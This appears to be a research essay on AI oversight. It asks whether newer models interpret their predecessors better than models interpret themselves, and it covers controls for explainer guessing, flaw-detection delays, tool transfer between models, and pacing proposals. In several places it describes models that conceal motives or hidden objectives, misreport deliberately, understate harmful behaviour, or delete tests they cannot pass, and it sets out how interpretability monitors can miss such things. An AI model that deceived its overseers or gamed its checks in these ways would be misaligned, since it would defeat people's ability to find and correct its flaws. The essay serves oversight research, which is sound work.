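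### Explanations that add nothing to the transcript

*Would this change your answer?* applied the text-only baseline to explanations of ordinary behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed its inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 read transcripts of cases like this and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. It did no better when it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder on the target model. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when the target was Qwen3 8B. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools but found none.

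The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were already visible in the transcript. For edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6% of the NLA's outputs described that part of the prompt as the cause.

In a post about the study, the same researchers note that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards lack a comparison with someone who only reads the transcript, so it is unclear how much the NLA added in those cases. They also point out that auditors mostly want to know what a model believed, such as whether it knew it was cheating, and the tools may be better at that than at predicting the effect of an edit.

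### How guessing can create a successor advantage

The effect on comparisons between models can be put in a simple formula. Let r be the chance that an explainer reads the target's answer directly. If it fails, let c be the chance that it recovers enough of the text, and k the chance that it then knows the answer. The share of correct answers is

q = r + (1 − r) × c × k.

Suppose that an older model O and a newer model N read O's activations equally well, with r = 0.3 and c = 0.8, but that N knows more, so k is 0.9 for N and 0.5 for O. Then

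- q(O,O) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58
- q(N,O) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80.

The successor advantage is 22 points, even though N reads the activations no better than O does. On questions about facts that only O has learned, k is 0 for N, and N's score falls to 0.3.

These numbers assume that the grader marks answers against the facts. If the grader marks them against O's beliefs, guessing favours O instead, because O's guesses come from those same beliefs. O's advantage would then look like privileged access.

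Several controls help to separate reading from guessing:

| Control | What the experimenter does | Sign of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | Asks the question with the activations left out | The score hardly falls |
| Text only | Gives the explainer the text instead of the activations | The score is as good or better |
| Rebuilt text | Rebuilds the text from the activations and has another model answer from it | The score is as good or better |
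| Swapped activations | Uses activations from the same words in a different context | The answer stays the same |
| Facts only the target knows | Fine-tunes the target on invented facts | The score falls to chance |
| Facts only the explainer knows | Asks about things the target never learned | The score stays above chance |

The easiest control is to leave out the activations, which *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends making standard. This catches answers that come entirely from the explainer's general knowledge, but not text inversion, because removing the activations also removes the clues to the text. Swapping activations does catch text inversion, provided a probe first confirms that the two sets differ in the relevant way.

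A fair test of a successor advantage would apply the same controls to both explainers, because a text-only baseline for O doesn't measure how well N can guess from the text.

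## What a lasting gap would mean for oversight

Suppose researchers applied these controls at several releases in a row and found each time that the new model explained its predecessor better than it explained itself. No published experiment has found this pattern. If it existed, overseers would always understand the newest model least, because they would get a good account of each model only when its successor was released.

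This argument is an inference from the definitions, and it assumes without saying so that the next model, P, will explain N better than N explains itself. The predecessor gap, q(N,O) − q(N,N), doesn't show this, because it compares two targets, and N may simply be harder to explain than O. In that case, P may explain N no better than N does, and overseers would gain nothing by waiting for P. The benefit of waiting is P's successor advantage over N, q(P,N) − q(N,N). A gap without this advantage would be worse than a lag, because no later release would close it.

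### How long a flaw would go unseen

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer releases a model every four months, and each model has some flaws, such as a habit of deleting tests it can't pass. On release day, a model reading itself finds any given flaw with probability p = 0.3. Each later model reads it once, on its own release day, and finds the flaw with probability s = 0.8. If these chances are all independent, then out of ten flaws 3 come to light at once, 5.6 after four months, 1.1 after eight months and most of the remainder after a year. The average time a flaw goes unseen is

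(1 − p) × g / s = 0.7 × 4 / 0.8 = 3.5 months,

where g is the number of months between releases. If the model read itself as well as its successors read it, p would also be 0.8 and the average would be 1 month. The gap therefore costs 2.5 months per flaw.

Releasing a model every two months would halve the average to 1.75 months, but seven of the ten flaws would still be unseen when the next model arrived. The number of unseen flaws may matter more than the length of the delay, because developers use their models to help build the next ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A model with seven undetected flaws would therefore help build the more capable interpreter that overseers were waiting for.

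The developer could audit more often instead, but the same model tends to miss the same flaws each time. Four independent self-audits with p = 0.3 would find 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of flaws, almost as many as the successor finds. If p is 0.3 because the model can recognise only 40% of its flaws, and finds each of those three times out of four, repeated audits will never find more than 40%. Developers could learn which case is closer to the truth by repeatedly auditing a model organism with many planted flaws and checking whether new ones keep turning up.

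### Whether findings about a predecessor carry forward

The lag would matter less if findings about the old model stayed true of the new one. Suppose that six of every ten flaws in a new model come from its predecessor, and that the developer checks the new model for every flaw it finds in the old one. An inherited flaw then escapes on release day only if the new model misses it in both places, with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A new flaw still escapes with probability 0.7. The overall chance is

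0.6 × 0.14 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.364,

and the average time unseen falls from 3.5 months to 1.8. About three quarters of the flaws that escape are new ones.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, examined how far explanations of one checkpoint apply to others. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints each, covering 300 billion tokens of training. They traced circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and measured only behaviour in larger ones, up to 12 billion. The four tasks were completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, giving a war an end year later than its start year, and making a verb agree with its subject. For each task and checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's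 performance when they corrupted everything else.

The components changed a good deal. In Pythia-160M, one attention head began copying the right name after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences, such as "Thursday" to "Friday", stopped doing so near the end of training, just as another head started. The model's performance stayed about the same throughout.

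The algorithm was more stable than the individual heads. In the task with Mary and John, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to direct attention away from "John", and a last group copies "Mary" or lowers the probability of the repeated name. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance passed through each of these steps at successive checkpoints. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. Larger Pythia models used much the same steps. An overseer's description of how a model does something can therefore remain accurate after the record of which heads do it is out of date. A monitor attached to the original sequence head would have stopped working even though the model's behaviour had not changed.

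There were exceptions. Pythia-160M, unlike the larger models, had no heads specialised in detecting duplicate names. The circuit for choosing pronouns changed substantially even late in training. Larger models also used more components, and the correlations between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. Tigges and colleagues followed the algorithm over time only for the task with Mary and John, and they studied a single model family on tasks that small models can do. They think results may well differ for more complex tasks. Recognising a test or concealing a shortcut is presumably more complex than choosing between two names.

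*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* reports similar stability for features across 32 snapshots each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. In the smaller model, most then persisted in more than 60% of the snapshots. This is close to the 66% maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, since 11 of the 32 snapshots come from before that step. Feature directions turned almost at right angles around step 1,000 and rotated slowly afterwards. A verbalizer trained midway would therefore receive familiar features at slightly different angles.

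More complex features tended to form later. The correlation between a feature's complexity and when it peaked was 0.31, based on complexity grades that Claude Sonnet 4 gave to 100 features. If this tendency extends to features that represent being tested or hiding something, a reader trained on an early snapshot would be most likely to miss the content that overseers care about.

### Newer evidence on what transfers

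Both Pythia studies stop at the end of pretraining, before a developer turns the model into an assistant. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares checkpoints from before and after that step, using probes that detect information about a text's authorship. At positions within the text, a probe trained on one checkpoint worked almost as well on the other. At the position where the model forms its answer, the probes transferred only partially, and hardly at all for Gemma 3 4B on one set of texts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds a similar divide between separate models. Their activations scored 0.875 on a 0-to-1 similarity scale before the point of decision and 0.274 after it. The paper concludes that findings about how models process their input should carry over from one model to another, but findings about late-layer reasoning probably won't.

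How well a tool works on later checkpoints also depends on its design. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe trained at step 200,000 of OLMo 3's pretraining predicted the final checkpoint's task success with an AUC of about 0.75. The AUC of a LoRA version fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

The most encouraging results come from Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They took 11 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters and moved three tools between all 110 pairs. One tool was the direction that makes a model refuse a request, and the others detected correct answers and positive reviews. They translated each tool with a linear map, much like the Gemma adapters described earlier, and measured

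recovery = (effect of the moved tool − no effect) / (effect of the target's own tool − no effect),

where "no effect" is the result without any tool. With a map fitted to ordinary questions, the refusal direction recovered 54% of the effect. Adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, without labels from the target, raised this to 102%, so the moved direction worked as well as the target's own. Random directions recovered at most 1%. Size hardly mattered, since a direction from Llama 3.2 1B steered Llama 3.1 70B at 101%. Tools also moved well between base and instruction-tuned models, although the one for correct answers to science questions recovered only 61% to 92%.

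The extra prompts helped because a map can transfer only what its training data covers. Suppose a tool in a two-number activation space is the direction (3, 4), which has length 5. If activations on the training prompts vary only in the first number, the map learns nothing about the second and transfers only (3, 0). The tool's *coverage*, the fraction of its length that the map transfers, is then 3/5 = 0.6. A map fitted only to mathematics problems recovered 2% of the refusal effect.

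This is better news for known hazards than for unknown ones. People know what a harmful request looks like, so they can supply prompts that cover refusal. They can't do the same for a flaw that appears only in situations nobody has thought of. Armstrong and colleagues also cite work by Syed, who moved a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families and found that random directions changed behaviour about as much. Poor coverage may explain this result.

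Barez and colleagues also warn that testing an intermediate checkpoint gives limited assurance about the final model, because a capability can appear after a small amount of further training. They describe a test that might flag some changes, in which a researcher averages two checkpoints' weights in varying proportions and measures how well each mixture predicts text. If mixtures perform worse than both checkpoints, that suggests the checkpoints work differently, but the absence of a drop doesn't guarantee that they work the same way.

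These results make it reasonable to check each new model for its predecessor's known flaws, as the developer does in the example, but they give little reason to think the model has no other flaws.

### What overseers should do about each cause

The best response to a lag depends on what causes it, and none of the studies covered so far tests the responses that follow.

If newer models explain better because they are more capable, a developer can use any stronger model, including a competitor's, without waiting for its own next model. Developers should then interpret older models that are still in use again whenever a stronger explainer becomes available. Only the developer of the strongest model would have no stronger explainer to use. It could give its existing explainer more samples, tools and time, and keep the strongest model out of important work until the results are good enough. It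 would also need to control for guessing by the explainer.

If similarity matters most, the best reader is a copy of the target, and overseers face no lag because developers can start training the copy as soon as the target exists. The evidence on activations tends to support this view, especially the results for Llama 3.1 8B and its close relatives. If so, developers should build a reader from each release's final weights, or measure how far the activations have moved before reusing an old one. Waiting for a successor could even be counterproductive if the developer trains it from scratch, because the successor would then need an adapter.

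If a model's limits in describing itself come from training, the remedy may be simple. Blandfort and Pawar found that models understated harmful behaviour when asked about "you", so an auditor could present the target's record as another system's. If a deeper limit remained, the natural interpreter would be a closely related but different model. Developers could make one by *forking* a training run, which means continuing from one checkpoint along two paths that differ in a single factor, such as the order of the data. Barez and colleagues describe forks as a way to study training, but developers could also use each fork to interpret the other.

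A fork would be at a disadvantage in explaining a model's behaviour because the two differ. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, a closely related copy scored about 9.5 points lower than the changed Qwen model at explaining the changed model's behaviour. A fork would give the better explanation only if self-description reduced accuracy by more than the difference between the forks does.

An overseer who doesn't know what causes the gap could test a copy, a fork and the strongest outside model as explainers on the same model organisms at each release. If the same explainers also interpreted the previous release, the tests would fill in much of the missing explainer-by-target grid.

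### When the best reader is a near-copy

Even if a near-copy explains its target best, it may share the target's errors. If both learned from the same faulty data that a shortcut is acceptable, the reader may describe the shortcut without marking it as unusual. The reader of Claude Opus 4.6 may have learned the same association with Russian that it reported in its target. In that case, the shared error made the fault more visible. In Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment, it had the opposite effect, since oracles trained on models that hid a word were worse at reporting that word.

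A copy may also share its target's motives, so if the target conceals something because of a goal, the copy may conceal it too. The reader built from Anthropic's altered Haiku 3.5 did reveal that model's motive, and the reconstruction reward gives such readers some incentive to do so. But a model that has worked out what its reader is for could still conceal something.

These risks argue for adding a second, unrelated explainer even if it is worse. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of flaws that two readers miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

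m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)].

Suppose two copies of the target each miss 30% of flaws, mostly the same ones (ρ = 0.9). Together they miss 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.21 = 28%, so the second copy adds almost nothing. Replacing it with an unrelated model that misses 50% of flaws, with ρ = 0.1, lowers the joint miss rate to 17%. These numbers are invented too, and the unrelated model would probably raise more false alarms, which people would have to investigate.

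No two language models are entirely independent, since they learn from much of the same text and, as Ashuach and colleagues found, tend to fail on the same questions. Using another developer's model also doesn't help much if models from one family do the rest of the work. Claude models wrote the first training data for the Opus 4.6 reader, investigated the altered Haiku and graded the reports, so an error they share could pass through every step.

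### Concerns and safeguards in the 2026 survey

Barez and colleagues rate self-explanation as having low robustness to deception. They list four ways in which it can fail:

- The model may confabulate, giving a fluent account modelled on how people explain themselves.
- Its confidence may bear little relation to its accuracy.
- Its account may change with the wording of the question.
- It may misreport deliberately, to please a user or to hide an objective.

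They consider self-reports useful for suggesting hypotheses and deciding what to investigate first. But self-reports can't establish that a model has no hidden objective or provide formal guarantees, and they can't be relied on when the model has a strong incentive to mislead. Being unable to rule out a hidden objective is a serious limitation for oversight, because approving a release usually depends on a claim that something is absent.

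Using another model as the explainer creates further problems. A faulty explainer can repeat its mistake across every feature it labels, and a polished report may lead people to trust an incomplete analysis. Barez and colleagues also warn of feedback loops, in which developers use automated explanations to improve models that then produce the next explanations. Scores could keep rising without any gain in understanding. A chain of successors would form such a loop if each model interpreted its predecessor and learned from the findings.

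Four checks have been proposed for self-reports: changing the feature or information that the model says it used to see whether its answer changes, comparing the report with the results of other methods, repeating the question in different words, and testing whether confidence tracks accuracy. Rewording the question is the weakest protection against shared errors, because a reader with a stable misconception will repeat it however the question is phrased. Intervening on the target is stronger, because the result doesn't depend on what the reader believes.

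For automated explanations, the survey recommends five layers of safeguards:

- Human experts review a random sample, for example 5%, without knowing which explanations automated checks have flagged.
- The pipeline repeats explanations with different settings or explainers and tests some by activation patching.
- Auditors plant deceptive features to see whether they fool the pipeline.
- Auditors measure its error rate on components whose function they already know.
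- Regulators treat untested findings as hypotheses, and review earlier analyses when the pipeline improves or the developer fine-tunes the target.

A 5% sample catches common faults much better than rare ones. Out of 1,000 explanations, people would read 50. If a fault affects 2% of all the explanations, the chance that people see at least one example is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If only one explanation reveals a dangerous habit and the pipeline has mislabelled it, the chance that people read it is 5%. The planted features and causal tests therefore matter more than the sample for catching the flaws in the worked example.

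The fifth safeguard addresses the lag most directly. Each release should trigger a new analysis of old models, because a better explainer may reveal more about them, and a review of old findings, because they may no longer hold for a fine-tuned target. Barez and colleagues also want reports to state how much of the model an analysis covered. A successor can later extend a claim such as "We found no deception among the most influential tenth of the components."

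### Checkpoints, access and waiting periods

Investigators can use a successor to re-examine its predecessor only if the developer has kept the predecessor's weights. Intermediate checkpoints also let them find out when a flaw appeared and which training data preceded it, but Barez and colleagues note that researchers still have difficulty obtaining these checkpoints. Keeping the old readers and adapters would help later investigators distinguish changes in the target model from changes in the explainer.

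Outside evaluators need more than ordinary access to use these methods. Anyone with access to a chat service can test a model's behaviour, but reading its activations requires the weights or recordings made from them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Anthropic has begun such an arrangement with METR. To provide a second, unrelated explainer, such an agreement would have to let evaluators run their own reader on the developer's checkpoints. This is an inference from the problem of shared errors and isn't stated in the proposal.

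Amodei also wants developers to assess risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally. If the gap lasts, overseers will know least about a model when internal use begins, so an assessment at public release would come too late.

The proposal closest to the lag argument is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. Amodei presents this as a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argues for slowing down to give risk prevention time to keep up. Neither limiting the speed of self-improvement nor giving risk prevention more time depends on a predecessor gap as a reason for delay.

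If the gap lasted, a wait during which the new model was banned from capabilities research would still let it read its predecessor, which probably helped to build it. In the example, seven of the predecessor's ten flaws are still unseen when the new model arrives. The new model would find 5.6 of them, and the developer could check whether it had inherited any before letting it work on its own successor. The developer could also use those weeks to train a reader on the final weights and have outsiders repeat the work. The wait would not provide a better reader of the new model, because that reader would be the next model.

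The wait would also delay the next model, which could interpret the current one better. If the interval between releases grew from four months to five, the average time a flaw goes undetected in the original example would rise from 3.5 months to 4.4. But an undetected flaw would have less influence on the next model. The wait therefore seems worthwhile if a flaw's worst effects come through the models that the flawed model helps to build, but not if they come from ordinary use, which the wait does not restrict.

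Critics disagree about whether the proposed delay is long enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, with high uncertainty. Lifland supports the wait but wants it to be longer, and wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

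Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland expects this would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

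Whether 14 days is enough to read a model depends on the cost of building the reader, which would be far higher for a frontier model than for Gemma 3 27B. A fixed wait also doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn anything. A regulator worried about a lasting gap could instead require the developer to show, before the wait ends, that its readers find planted flaws in copies of the new model at an agreed rate.
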